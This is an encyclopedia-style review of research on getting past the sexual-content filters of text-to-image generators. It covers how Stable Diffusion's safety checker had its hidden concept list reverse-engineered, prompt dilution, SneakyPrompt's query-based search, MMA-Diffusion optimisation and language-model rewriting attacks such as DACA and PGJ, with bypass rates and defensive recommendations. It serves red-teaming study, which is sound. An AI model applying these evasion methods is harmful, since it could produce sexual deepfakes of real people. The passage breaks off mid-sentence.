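# Research on circumventing the sexual-content filters of text-to-image generators

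## How an image generator is built and where its filters sit

A text-to-image model is an AI system that produces an image from a written description, called a prompt. These systems reached a wide audience in 2022 with DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Many providers forbid sexual images and enforce the rule with filters, which are separate programs that check the prompt, the finished image or both. Since 2022, researchers have tried to get past these filters to find weaknesses that can then be fixed, a practice security specialists call red-teaming.

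The filters matter most to people who never agreed to appear in a sexual image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety report from September 2026, warns that without safeguards, the model's greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes, including sexual imagery of real people. Providers' rules usually also cover images in which no real person appears, partly because of their audience. Midjourney, for example, had by 2023 limited its output to what a PG-13 film could show. Another reason is probably that a rule protecting only real victims would be hard to enforce, because a program working only from the pixels cannot reliably tell an invented face from a private individual's, or a young adult from a minor.

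### One prompt, from the user to the picture

Suppose a user types "a cat asleep on a red sofa". The prompt goes first to a prompt checker, which refuses it or lets it through. A text encoder then turns the words into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents their content. The generator uses that embedding to make a picture, which an image checker then passes or blocks. In *JailbreakDiffBench*, a benchmark for attacks and filters, Jin, Weng and colleagues write this system as a triple (C_p, D, C_i) of prompt checker, generator and image checker. Each checker returns 1 for "pass" and 0 for "block", and the user gets an image only when both return 1.

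Most generators in this research are diffusion models, which make pictures out of noise. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, describe the procedure. In training, a program mixes a real picture x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The factor ᾱ_t shrinks as the step number t rises, so the picture is nearly intact at the first step and only noise at the last. A neural network learns to predict the noise ε from the mixture. To generate a picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time, while the text embedding guides each prediction towards the description. Early models took about 1,000 steps. A later method needs 15 to 20 runs of the network, according to Lu (2026) in *Generative Models*.

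A prompt checker saves the computation needed to make an image that users aren't allowed to see, and it can be very fast. Jin and colleagues timed a word list at one millisecond per prompt and small language classifiers at roughly 17 to 31 milliseconds. Image checkers were slower, with simple classifiers taking about 145 to 207 milliseconds and Llava Guard, a vision-language model (one that takes images and text together), taking more than 12 seconds.

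A prompt is usually processed by two separate programs, a checker that has learned to classify text and a text encoder that has learned to guide the picture. *AEIOU* (2024), a paper proposing a defence, argues that generic text classifiers are easier to circumvent because their decisions align only weakly with the generator they protect. An attacker needs a prompt that the checker classifies as harmless but that still leads the encoder to guide the generator towards the prohibited picture.

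### Embeddings, CLIP and thresholds

Embeddings are useful to a filter because similar content gets similar numbers. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom line divides out their lengths. A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

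Real embeddings hold hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a service bans cats, and the text "a photo of a cat" has the embedding (3, 4). An ordinary cat picture has the embedding (4, 3). The cosine between the two is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so a filter with a threshold of 0.9 blocks the picture. A picture of a fox at (24, 7) and one of a cat half hidden under a blanket at (0, 5) both score exactly 0.8, so no threshold on this score can separate them. A threshold of 0.9 lets both through, and a threshold of 0.75 blocks both.

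Comparing a text with an image in this way requires a model that puts both in one embedding space. The best-known is CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how it was trained on 400 million image–text pairs. According to OpenAI's own account, *CLIP*, the model was given an image and had to pick the text that belonged to it out of 32,768 candidates. To sort dogs from cats with the trained model, a user compares each picture with "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and takes the better match.

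CLIP is attractive to anyone building a filter because a new category needs only a name, not labelled pictures. But the choice of names has large effects. When OpenAI gave CLIP a set of labels that included derogatory terms such as "criminal", the model put about 32.3% of pictures of people aged 20 or under in the derogatory classes. Adding the label "child" reduced this to about 8.7%.

Thresholds are not comparable between filters because filters score prompts on different scales. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of how filters treat different dialects, lists the thresholds of two text filters. NSFW-T flags a prompt at a score of 0.5 (NSFW, "not safe for work", is the field's shorthand for sexual and other unsuitable content). Latent Guard compares the prompt with a set of harmful concepts and blocks it if the score is above 9.0131. This score cannot be a plain cosine, since a cosine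 never exceeds 1.

### Three types of filter

Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *SneakyPrompt*, found no existing classification of these filters and proposed one based on what a filter examines.

A text-based filter works on the prompt. It may be a blocklist, a trained classifier, or a rule that refuses any prompt whose embedding is too close to that of a listed word. An image-based filter works on the finished picture and is typically a classifier trained on images labelled as permitted or prohibited. It tends to miss kinds of prohibited content that its training images don't cover. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark covering several kinds of risk, the image classifier NSFW-I detected pornographic images well but did worse on the other categories.

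Text-and-image filters use both kinds of representation. The standard example is Stable Diffusion's filter, which compares the CLIP embedding of the finished picture with stored text embeddings of 17 unsafe concepts. Researchers recovered the list of concepts in 2022 by reverse-engineering the filter. The comparison doesn't use the user's prompt, so within the pipeline the filter is an image checker.

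*When Safety Collides* (2026) distinguishes filtering from two other protections, editing the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) and steering generation away from harmful content while it runs. Both change what the generator produces. However, Jin and colleagues note that an edited model may still be able to produce some prohibited content, and according to *AEIOU*, steering can remain vulnerable to prompts written to defeat it, so a filter may still have something to block.

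### What counts as a successful attack

Getting a prompt past a filter is easy if the prompt no longer asks for anything prohibited. A definition of success therefore has to cover the result as well. Jin and colleagues start from a prompt that requests prohibited content and an attack that rewrites it. The attack succeeds if:

1. the prompt checker passes the rewritten prompt;
2. the image checker passes the resulting image;
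3. a judge, which may be a person or a model, finds that the image is prohibited;
4. the image matches the original request.

Yang and colleagues had used a looser definition, which requires that the filter blocks the original prompt but passes the rewritten one, and that the two prompts yield similar images. It has no separate judge, so it assumes the filter was right to block the original.

The bypass rate is the share of attempts that the filters let through, whatever the image shows. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share that pass every filter and also yield a prohibited image, according to a stated judge. The two rates can differ widely. Jin and colleagues ran 400 prompts, covering several kinds of prohibited content, through an attack named DACA, which uses a language model to rewrite prompts. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the generator, 57% of the prompts (228) passed both checkers,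 but the ASR was 8.25% (33 prompts), and human annotators confirmed 8% (32 prompts).

Even this ASR leaves out the fourth condition. Another attack in the same test had a bypass rate and an ASR of 7% each, but only about 30% of the images matched the request. Papers also differ on what to count and who should judge, so a percentage is hard to interpret without its definition.

### Measuring the filter itself

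Other measures describe how well a filter sorts a fixed set of prompts or images. Recall is the share of prohibited items that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of permitted items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are prohibited.

Jin and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, as a prompt checker on 5,750 harmful prompts and 10,000 harmless ones. Its recall was 84% and its false positive rate 14%, for a precision of about 78%. But more than a third of the test prompts were harmful. If only 100 of every 10,000 prompts on a service were harmful, the same checker would catch 84 of them and wrongly flag about 1,360 of the 9,900 harmless ones, for a precision of about 6%. A filter that performs well on a benchmark may therefore be unusable on real traffic, and a provider may have good reason to choose one that misses more harmful prompts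 but wrongly flags fewer harmless ones.

False positives are a familiar annoyance to users. In *June 2026 (Theme: Through Time)* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, someone asked why the service had refused a picture of a woman eating pineapple pizza as "sexual". False positives also appear in figures that accompany OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). Blocking prompts and outputs kept the system from producing prohibited content in 95.5% of the cases drawn from outside testers' attacks, and the system avoided wrongful refusals in 94.1%. When the chat model could refuse requests too, the first figure rose to 97.1% and the second fell to 85.6%.

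### What the attacker can see

A result also depends on the attacker's access. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits*, a summary of the US standards institute's classification of attacks, describes white-box attackers as having full knowledge of a system and black-box attackers as having limited access. A white-box attacker can use an image generator's weights and internal calculations to work out how a change in the prompt would change the result. A black-box attacker sends prompts and sees only an image or a refusal.

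Much of the research assumes an attacker with more than query access to the model but less than full access. Yang and colleagues assume one who can only query the online service, and pays for each query, but who also has a text encoder on a local machine. For Stable Diffusion, this can be an exact copy of the model's own encoder, because the model uses a public version of CLIP. OpenAI had not released the version that DALL·E 2 used, so the attacker has to use a similar one, and the results may not carry over.

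An attack with more access to the generator is not always better at getting past the filter. In tests by Jin and colleagues, MMA, which they class as white-box, got about 5% of its prompts past the checkers, while the black-box DACA got more than half through. The prompt checker was GPT-4o-mini, whose internals neither attack could use. Their attack success rates (ASR) were much closer, at roughly 4% to 5% for MMA and 5% to 8% for DACA across seven generators.

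Hosted services run on the provider's computers, whereas anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, notes that users can neither examine nor modify a hosted service's safeguards. Bypassing them is therefore a real breach. The provider can also retrain a filter after an attack becomes public, which updates it for every user at once, or limit accounts whose requests are repeatedly refused.

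Whoever runs an open-weight model is its operator. An external filter is separate from the model's weights, so the operator can leave it out. The filter is still useful when the operator wants it, for instance on a public website built on Stable Diffusion, where its bypass rate is important. If the operator wants sexual images, the bypass rate is irrelevant, and any technical protection has to be in the weights, where further training may undo it.

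## The Stable Diffusion safety checker and how it was reverse-engineered

Stable Diffusion came with an external filter of this kind. Stability AI's August 2022 announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, described a "Safety Classifier" that the software included by default and whose parameters users could adjust, but it did not list what the classifier blocked. The classifier's code was public, but it contained the prohibited concepts only as long rows of numbers. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out the filter's procedure from the code and then recovered nearly the whole list of concepts.

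### The checking procedure

The checker in Stable Diffusion v1.4 works in four steps:

1. CLIP's image encoder turns the finished image into an embedding of 768 numbers.
2. The program computes the cosine similarity between this embedding and three stored "special care" vectors, which stand for depictions of children. If any of the three similarities exceeds its threshold, the program lowers every threshold in the next step by 0.01.
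3. The program computes the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and each of 17 stored concept vectors. Each concept has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22.
4. If at least one of the 17 similarities exceeds its threshold, the program replaces the image with a black one. Otherwise the user gets the image.

Write v for the image's embedding, c_i for the vector of concept i and τ_i for its threshold. Let δ be 0.01 if the image matches a special-care vector and 0 if it doesn't. The checker blocks the image if, for at least one i from 1 to 17,

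cos(v, c_i) > τ_i − δ

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix has the two values of δ reversed. In the actual code, which Hugging Face's *safety checker* reproduces, a match sets δ to 0.01, which makes the filter stricter. According to a comment in the code, a higher δ would also increase the number of harmless images blocked.

CLIP puts pictures and texts in different regions of its embedding space, and even a fitting caption seldom scores much above 0.3 with its picture. A threshold of about 0.2 is therefore not as low as it looks next to the 0.9 in the earlier cat example. The useful range of scores is narrow, so a change of 0.01 matters more than it seems to.

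The checker makes 17 comparisons and blacks out an image if any one of them exceeds its threshold, even slightly. It doesn't add up the results, so an image that stays just below every threshold passes, however many concepts it resembles. Nobody trained the checker on labelled images to find the best thresholds. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a contribution to the model's documentation, natolambert describes the values for the concepts as "hand-engineered".

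### Guessing the hidden concepts

Each stored vector was the CLIP embedding of a word or short phrase. Anyone with the encoder can turn a phrase into its vector, but there is no simple way to recover the phrase from the vector. Rando and colleagues therefore encoded candidate phrases and compared the results with the stored vectors, much as one would guess passwords from their stolen hashes.

A well-run website stores a hash of each password, a value that is easy to compute from the password but very hard to reverse. A thief who has the hashes can still use a dictionary attack, which means hashing every common password and looking for a match. This works against common words but not against long random passwords. The phrases in a content filter have to be common expressions for what it is meant to block, so a list of plausible guesses doesn't need to be very long.

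The attack needed the encoder that the developers had used, since another version of CLIP would give different vectors. The documentation didn't name it, but Rando and colleagues learned from proposed code changes that the developers had never merged that it was a public version of CLIP from OpenAI. They then computed embeddings for the 10,000 most common English words and for several shorter lists, including offensive words, body parts and the names of large Reddit forums. If an embedding had a cosine similarity of 1 with a stored vector, they had found the concept. The computation took about a minute on a graphics card that anyone could rent for less than a dollar.

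Two-word phrases were harder to guess, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 100 million ordered pairs. But CLIP gives similar texts similar vectors, so a single word from a hidden phrase scores high against that phrase's vector. The researchers kept the ten best single words for each unsolved vector, which left 100 ordered pairs to try, and guessed some of the phrases from those. A cryptographic hash would not reveal partial matches, because a guess that is wrong by one letter gives a completely different value.

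They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly. Their best guesses for the other two had cosine similarities of 0.93 and 0.95 with the stored vectors. They also recovered two of the three special-care concepts exactly, and their guess for the third had a similarity of 0.94.

After the paper came out, someone pointed the researchers to a plain list of the concepts in a repository belonging to LAION, the organisation that had compiled Stable Diffusion's training data. The list confirmed their exact matches and supplied the missing phrases. It had been online, but Stable Diffusion's documentation did not link to it and nothing explained its purpose. It contained five special-care concepts, while the checker used three, a difference the researchers could not explain.

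### What the list left out

All 17 concepts concerned nudity or sex, not violence or gore. When Rando and colleagues generated violent and otherwise disturbing images, including violent images of children, the checker did not block them. The special-care rule made no difference for the images of children because it only lowers the thresholds of the 17 sexual concepts.

This was probably the most important finding in the paper for developers who had built websites on Stable Diffusion and relied on the checker. Children were already using the model, and the documentation did not mention that the "Safety Classifier" covered only one kind of content.

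In *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a red-teaming project that collected many kinds of harmful output, the checker flagged only 40% of the images that people had marked as unsafe. The set included violence and harmful stereotypes, which the checker had no concepts for, so the 40% does not measure how well it detects sexual images.

The checker also had no way to recognise real people. Rando and colleagues could generate realistic pictures of public figures in absurd situations, which OpenAI prohibited on DALL·E at the time. The checker could therefore block a sexual deepfake only if it recognised the sexual content.

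### Prompt dilution

Sexual content could get past the checker too. Rando and colleagues describe prompt dilution, which adds unrelated details to a prompt. The resulting image still contains the prohibited content, but the added details move the image's embedding further from that of the prohibited concept. The method requires no knowledge of the 17 concepts.

The geometry is easy to see with invented vectors. Suppose again that a service bans cats. Let the concept "cat" be the vector (1, 0), and let everything unrelated to cats point along (0, 1), at right angles to it. An image with cat content of weight a and unrelated content of weight b has the embedding (a, b). Its similarity to the concept is

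cos = (a · 1 + b · 0) / (√(a² + b²) · 1) = a / √(a² + b²)

The weight b appears only in the denominator, so the similarity falls as b grows, even though a stays the same. In this example the cat always has a weight of 12:

| Weight of the cat (a) | Weight of unrelated content (b) | Similarity to "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 9 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 16 | 0.60 |
| 12 | 35 | 0.32 |

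A filter with a threshold of 0.7 blocks the images in the top three rows and passes the other two, although a person would find a cat in all five. The cosine measures what share of the embedding points towards cats, and a picture can break the rule against cats even when that share is below the threshold.

In real CLIP embeddings, even a plain picture of a cat scores far below 1 with the word "cat". If its score is s, and the added content is at right angles to both the word and the plain picture, the diluted image scores s · a / √(a² + b²). If s is 0.25 and the threshold is 0.20, the image passes the filter once b exceeds three quarters of a. Because CLIP's scores fall in a narrow range, even a clear match scores only slightly above the threshold.

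Research on CLIP gives this simple model some support. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports that when two images or two texts were joined, the embedding of the combination was roughly the average of the two separate embeddings, with weights very close to 0.5 each. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) reports that, for scenes with two objects, subtracting one object's part from the scene's embedding and adding another's gave a meaningful embedding of the edited scene, as expected if the embedding is close to a sum.

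If n unrelated objects have equal weight and lie at right angles to each other, the formula gives each a similarity of 1/√n. Four objects would score 0.5 each, and nine would score 0.33. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) measured the real decline on photographs with labelled objects and found that the more objects a photograph contained, the further its embedding lay from the label of any one of them. Beyond six to eight objects, the labels were no closer to the photograph than to images of random noise.

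The model is a simplification. Unrelated pictures are not exactly at right angles in CLIP, so adding content lowers the score less than the table suggests. Objects also differ in weight. In an example from *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026), the concept "dog" dropped out of the main components of an image's embedding when the dog moved from the centre to the edge. These studies used everyday objects, and none tested how much weight CLIP gives to sexual content in a crowded scene.

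Rando and colleagues suggest two ways to repair the filter. A program could cut the image into its components and check each one separately, so that the harmless parts no longer lower the score. In the cat example, the part with the cat would have a b close to 0 again. This would require many more comparisons for each image, and each one could raise a false alarm. Alternatively, developers could train CLIP further to give explicit content more weight in the embedding. Rando and colleagues also note that a prompt checker, which DALL·E already had, would make it harder to experiment with wordings.

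Dilution also affects newer image classifiers, which a later section covers. In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that these classifiers missed between 4.1% and 36% of nude and sexual images in a test that varied the harmless surroundings.

### How often dilution worked

Rando and colleagues give one success rate, for a single example prompt, whose explicit images got past the checker "around 50% of the time". They don't give the number of images, and they present the prompt as an illustration, not as part of a systematic test.

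Yang and colleagues later tested the dilution method for comparison with SneakyPrompt, their automated search for prompts that pass a filter. They used the example prompts printed in the 2022 paper because dilution by hand was hard to reproduce on a large scale. They counted a bypass only if the image still contained the prohibited content. The bypass rate was 33.30% when they used each prompt once and 23.51% when they used each prompt five times.

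The 50% and 23.51% figures are compatible, because a researcher illustrating a weakness picks a prompt that shows it well, and an average over several prompts will usually be lower. Both figures are very rough. A rate of 33.30% is about what one success in three attempts would give, and with so few prompts, the drop to 23.51% could easily be chance. The second decimal place is meaningless here. The 23.51% figure can't be a simple share of 15 or 30 attempts, so it must involve more images or some kind of averaging.

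Even the lower rate is a problem for a filter if users can try again. The starting noise, which is determined by a number called the seed, differs each time, so the same prompt can produce an image that the checker blocks and then one that it passes. If each attempt had an independent 23.51% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 55% in three attempts and 93% in ten. The real chances are lower, because some prompts may almost never work. The checker's own warning message includes the advice to try again "with a different prompt and/or seed", which is as useful to someone trying to get past the filter as it is to a user with a false alarm.

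None of the examples passed DALL·E 2's filter when Yang and colleagues tried them. OpenAI hadn't published how that filter worked, so it is unclear from this result whether the filter resisted dilution or refused the prompts because of their wording.

### Harmless images that the checker blocked

The checker also blocked images that broke no rule. Rando and colleagues generated 15 images, using different seeds, from a prompt for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit. The checker blocked 8 of the 15, none of them explicit. When they replaced the name with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none of the images.

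The blocked images all exceeded the threshold for the concept "nsfw". The researchers conclude that CLIP places pictures of Trump close to that label. CLIP learned its associations from pictures and texts on the internet, so it probably associates a vague label such as "nsfw" with whatever people online use it for, including things unrelated to nudity. The checker also blocked some abstract pictures that a Twitter user had shared.

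Fifteen images of one person are weak evidence, but *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) later ran the same checker on three collections of harmless photographs. It wrongly flagged 131 of 11,685 photographs without people (1.1%), 144 of 11,628 from a standard research collection of everyday scenes (1.2%), and 520 of 11,106 from a collection gathered more loosely from the web (4.7%). If the checker errs as often on generated images as on photographs, a website with 10,000 harmless requests a day might wrongly block about 110 to 470 of them.

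The checker wrongly flagged sausages, bananas and doughnuts, while the two other classifiers in the audit flagged none of the pictures that showed only food. Leu and colleagues suspected that some of the checker's hidden concepts described things with similar shapes. They wrote that nobody had revealed the 17 concepts, although Rando and colleagues had published them two years earlier.

The checker made more errors on some groups of people than on others. In the web collection, the false positive rate was 5.5% for pictures of women and 4.1% for pictures of men. In the collection of everyday scenes, the rates were nearly equal. An earlier study, *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), found a larger difference, with women appearing in 35% of the original images but accounting for 52% of the checker's "unsafe" labels. Leu and colleagues also found a higher error rate for people with lighter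 skin (5.2%) than for people with darker skin (1.6%), but they advise caution because their sample contained about eight times as many people with lighter skin.

The audit's table gives the highest rate, 9.1%, for pictures of children. This fits the special-care rule, which lowers the thresholds for those pictures. But the audit's text gives the highest rate for this checker to the group aged 15 to 29, and it isn't clear which is right.

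How much these errors matter depends on what the checker is used for. Schramowski (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, declined to use it to measure how often a generator produced inappropriate images, because of its high false positive rate, but considered it suitable for warning users and withholding images that might be inappropriate. A user loses one picture when the checker wrongly withholds it, whereas a false positive in a measurement distorts the result.

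### The argument over secrecy

When Rando and colleagues sent the developers their findings, the developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect. They said one reason for hiding the concepts was to minimise users' exposure to explicit content.

 The documentation text by natolambert gives the other reason: the concepts were "intentionally hidden to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter".

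Rando and colleagues accept that sparing users a list of explicit words is a valid aim, but they think the disadvantages of secrecy outweigh it. They cite the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle, now basic to computer security, that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows how it works. Secrecy kept application developers from finding out what the filter missed and adding their own protections. A hidden list can also conceal censorship, since outsiders can't check whether it contains only what its makers claim.

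The comparison with cryptography is limited because a cipher can be public as long as its key is secret, and a content filter has no key. Someone who knows exactly how a filter decides can test images against it privately until one passes, so keeping the details secret may slow an attacker down for a while if the filter is part of a hosted service. But Stable Diffusion's developers had already published the code, the vectors and the thresholds. Anyone could run the checker privately without knowing the words, and dilution didn't require them either. Hiding the words deprived honest developers of information and added about a minute of computing for an attacker.

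In the discussion under natolambert's text, a user asked for "at least broad hints" about what the filter detected besides nudity. A sentence saying that it covered only sexual content would have answered the question without exposing anyone to explicit language. The later *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* from CompVis, the research group that shared the checker, still has "More information needed" under test data, metrics and results.

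Stability AI's general position is closer to that of its critics. In *Stable Safety*, its statement of safety commitments, the company praises open models because researchers and authorities can "look under the hood". Rando and colleagues could examine the checker because it was open, and they ask developers of both open and closed models to also document their filters.

They also recommend that developers keep a public, regularly updated list of known weaknesses, as the software industry does for security flaws, and name a contact for people who find new ones. They favour releasing a model in stages, so that problems are found while few people have it. Stability AI first released its model to researchers, but made it public just 12 days later. The researchers' version lacked the checker until three days before the public release, so outsiders had almost no time to test the checker.

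Finally, they recommend removing sensitive images from the training data, which they expect to be much more effective than any output filter. A model that has seen few sexual images is less able to produce them.

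## Automated search for prompts that pass the filter

Diluting a prompt by hand takes time and skill with wording. In May 2023, Yang and colleagues published SneakyPrompt, the first automated framework for finding adversarial prompts, which pass a filter and still yield the prohibited picture. SneakyPrompt tries one altered prompt after another and uses each reply from the service to choose the next. Later methods use an open model or a language model to prepare the whole prompt in advance.

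### Why there is something to find

A prompt checker and a generator's text encoder have learned different tasks. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, call the resulting mismatch the filter-generator discrepancy. Write A_F(x, c) for how recognisable a concept c is to the filter in prompt x, and A_G(x, c) for how recognisable it is to the generator. An attacker wants an altered prompt x′ for which

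A_F(x′, c) ≪ A_F(x, c) and A_G(x′, c) ≈ A_G(x, c)

In the simplest case, a service bans pictures of cats using a word list that contains only "cat". The prompt "a kitten on a sofa" passes, and the generator draws a cat. A longer list can block this prompt, and a trained classifier can block many like it. But people can describe a picture in many ways, and a filter covers only some of them. In *Harnessing LLM to Attack LLM-Guarded Text-to-Image Models*, Deng and Chen (2023) consider this the root cause of these attacks.

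Nobody can observe A_F and A_G directly, but measurements by Yang and colleagues give a rough idea of them. They compared prohibited prompts with the altered versions that SneakyPrompt had found. For one text classifier, the average score fell from 0.976 to 0.482, just below the cut-off of 0.5. The similarity between the original request and the resulting picture fell only from 0.298 to 0.267, which is close to the average of 0.274 that Deng and Chen measured between 100 harmless prompts and their pictures.

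The filter's average score is close to the cut-off, probably because the search can stop soon after a prompt passes. A slightly lower cut-off would have caught many of these prompts, but the program would have kept searching.

Yang and colleagues explain the search geometrically. Prompts with nearly the same meaning as the original form a ball around it in embedding space, and the filter's boundary cuts through this ball. The search has to find a point in the part of the ball on the permitted side. A provider could move the boundary until the whole ball is on the prohibited side, but the filter would then also block harmless prompts nearby.

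If one candidate prompt in 1,000 both passes the filter and keeps the meaning, random guessing takes 1,000 queries on average to produce a single picture. That would be expensive, and a provider can easily notice an account with hundreds of refusals. A practical attack therefore needs a better way of choosing candidates.

### How SneakyPrompt learns

SneakyPrompt aims to find, with few queries, a prompt that passes the filter and produces a picture that keeps the meaning of the original request. It uses the service's replies and a local text encoder.

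The program replaces the words most likely to trigger the filter and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. It chooses the replacements by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. In simplified form, the reward r for a candidate in round q is

r = cos(picture, original request), if the filter passes the candidate

r = −k · q, if the filter blocks it

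The constant k is small, so the penalty for a refusal starts low and grows as the search goes on. The program compares the picture with the text of the original request because the filter blocks that request, so no original picture exists.

After each round, the program adjusts itself to reduce the loss −r · ln P, where P is the probability it gave the replacements it chose. If r is positive, the loss falls when P rises, so the program becomes more likely to make similar choices, and if r is negative, it becomes less likely to. The search ends when the picture is similar enough to the request or the program reaches its limit on rounds.

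Yang and colleagues illustrated this with a harmless experiment. They added their own filter after DALL·E 2 to block cats and dogs, then used SneakyPrompt to search for ways around it. The program replaced the animals' names with made-up words. These prompts got past the filter, and the pictures still showed cats and dogs.

A text encoder can process a made-up word because it breaks unfamiliar words into fragments and computes an embedding from those. Some combinations of fragments produce an embedding close to that of "cat", though a person reading the prompt probably couldn't tell which animal to expect.

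In a larger version of the experiment, the SneakyPrompt researchers generated 100 prompts about cats and dogs with ChatGPT and used an image classifier trained on ten kinds of animals as the filter. SneakyPrompt got past this filter 99% of the time, using about 17 queries on average.

### What SneakyPrompt achieved

For the main tests, Yang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 200 prompts with sexual, violent or otherwise disturbing content. They ran the search against five filters on Stable Diffusion and against DALL·E 2's own filter. As in their test of dilution, they counted a bypass only if the picture still showed the prohibited content. Re-use means entering a prompt again after the search has found it.

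| Filter | Bypass rate, new prompt | Bypass rate, re-use | Average queries per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 100% | 100% | 2.3 |
| Text classifier | 79% | 100% | 19.7 |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 100% | 69% | 9.5 |
| Image classifier | 100% | 72% | 17.2 |
| Image classifier built on CLIP | 100% | 70% | 22.3 |
| Animal classifier (cats and dogs) | 99% | 59% | 17.3 |
| DALL·E 2's own filter | 57% | 100% | 24.5 |

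The paper defines the bypass rate as successes divided by queries, but its reported rates can't follow that definition, because a search that takes 9.5 queries on average can't succeed on 100% of them. The rates make sense only as shares of requests or of finished searches. The paper also doesn't separate sexual from violent prompts, so the 57% for DALL·E 2 is not a figure for sexual content alone.

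The results in the re-use column depend on whether the filter checks the prompt or the image. A word list or text classifier produces the same result each time it checks a given prompt. An image checker may block a later image from a prompt that passed before, because the starting noise changes. DALL·E 2 passed every re-used prompt, which suggests that its filter relied mainly on the prompt.

Against Stable Diffusion's checker, the learning program needed an average of 9.5 queries, compared with 189 for a greedy search and 1,094 for brute force. The attacker didn't need an exact copy of the generator's text encoder. With a different version of CLIP, the bypass rate stayed at 100% and the number of queries barely changed, though the pictures were somewhat further from the target. The test covered only Stable Diffusion, so it doesn't show how much the mismatch mattered on DALL·E 2.

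Yang and colleagues offer thin evidence for their conclusion that larger filters resist the attack better. The text classifier, with about 67 million parameters, was by far the largest and did best on Stable Diffusion, but it was also a different kind of filter from the image classifiers. The smaller of the two general image classifiers had about a tenth as many parameters as the other but took more queries to defeat.

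The result on DALL·E 2 now has only historical value. OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* gave 12 May 2026 as the shutdown date for DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, and Notebookcheck later confirmed that OpenAI had removed both from its developer interface that day. Even so, the test showed that an attacker could defeat a commercial filter with a few dozen queries and no knowledge of its design.

### Optimisation with the internals of an open model

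An attacker with the weights of an open model can search for prompts without learning from refusals. In *MMA-Diffusion*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024) use the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to calculate how each possible change to a prompt would move its embedding. Their program starts from random text and repeatedly makes changes that bring the embedding closer to that of the prohibited request, while excluding a list of sensitive words. The attacker can then send the prompt to a closed service, in the hope that its text encoder has learned similar associations from similar data. The prompts are mostly strings of word fragments and punctuation that make no sense to a reader.

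On Stable Diffusion 1.5 itself, about 83% of the prompts produced at least one explicit image in four attempts. On SDXL, a later model with a different structure, about 74% did, but only about 45% did when each prompt had a single attempt. The researchers used automatic classifiers to judge the results, and the only prompt filter was a simple one they had added.

The paper's headline success rate of 83.33% on Midjourney overstates how well the method worked for sexual content. The test covered 30 requests on six themes, with ten adversarial prompts for each request, and counted a request as a success if any of the ten worked. One theme was pictures of well-known people, which Midjourney did not block at all. Of the 50 prompts on the adult theme, 22% passed the filter, and 18% of those led to a sexual image, for an overall rate of 3.96%, or about two prompts. On Leonardo.Ai, another service,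 64% passed the filter and 38% of all the prompts led to a sexual image.

The attack also had trouble depicting particular people. The program left the names of the politicians and celebrities it was targeting out of its prompts, and the pictures often showed someone associated with the target instead, such as Barack Obama in place of Joe Biden. Blocking a list of names may therefore protect well-known people better than blocking a list of sexual words, at least against this method, but it would not protect anyone whose name isn't on the list.

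### Rewriting by a language model

Made-up words are easy to spot, and by late 2023 some services were checking prompts with language models, which could refuse a prompt simply because it made no sense. Deng and Chen responded with DACA ("divide-and-conquer attack"), which uses a language model to describe the parts of the intended picture separately in neutral terms and then joins the descriptions into fluent text. No single part needs to sound objectionable, although the generator combines them all in one picture. The attacker doesn't have to query the image service while preparing the prompt. With GPT-4, a prompt cost an average of 3.5 cents.

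Deng and Chen tested 100 sensitive prompts in five categories. On DALL·E 3, an average of 74.8% of the GPT-4 rewrites passed, but only 44% of the erotic ones did. When five other language models did the rewriting, between 23% and 45% of the erotic prompts passed. On Midjourney, two of the five erotic prompts in the sample passed.

Re-use rates were higher, at 75% and 80% for erotic prompts on the two services. But Deng and Chen re-used only prompts that had already produced good images, so these rates don't apply to newly rewritten prompts.

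These figures are all bypass rates. Deng and Chen noticed that erotic and bloody images matched the original requests less well than images in the other three categories, which fits the wide gap between bypass rate and ASR that Jin and colleagues later found for DACA.

Instead of describing a scene piece by piece, a language model can replace only the sensitive words. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models*, call their version PGJ. The model looks for a phrase whose meaning is far from that of the prohibited word but which would look much the same in a picture. On a service that banned the moon, such a phrase might be "a round white lamp in the night sky". If P stands for how something looks and S for what it means, the replacement θ for a word δ should satisfy

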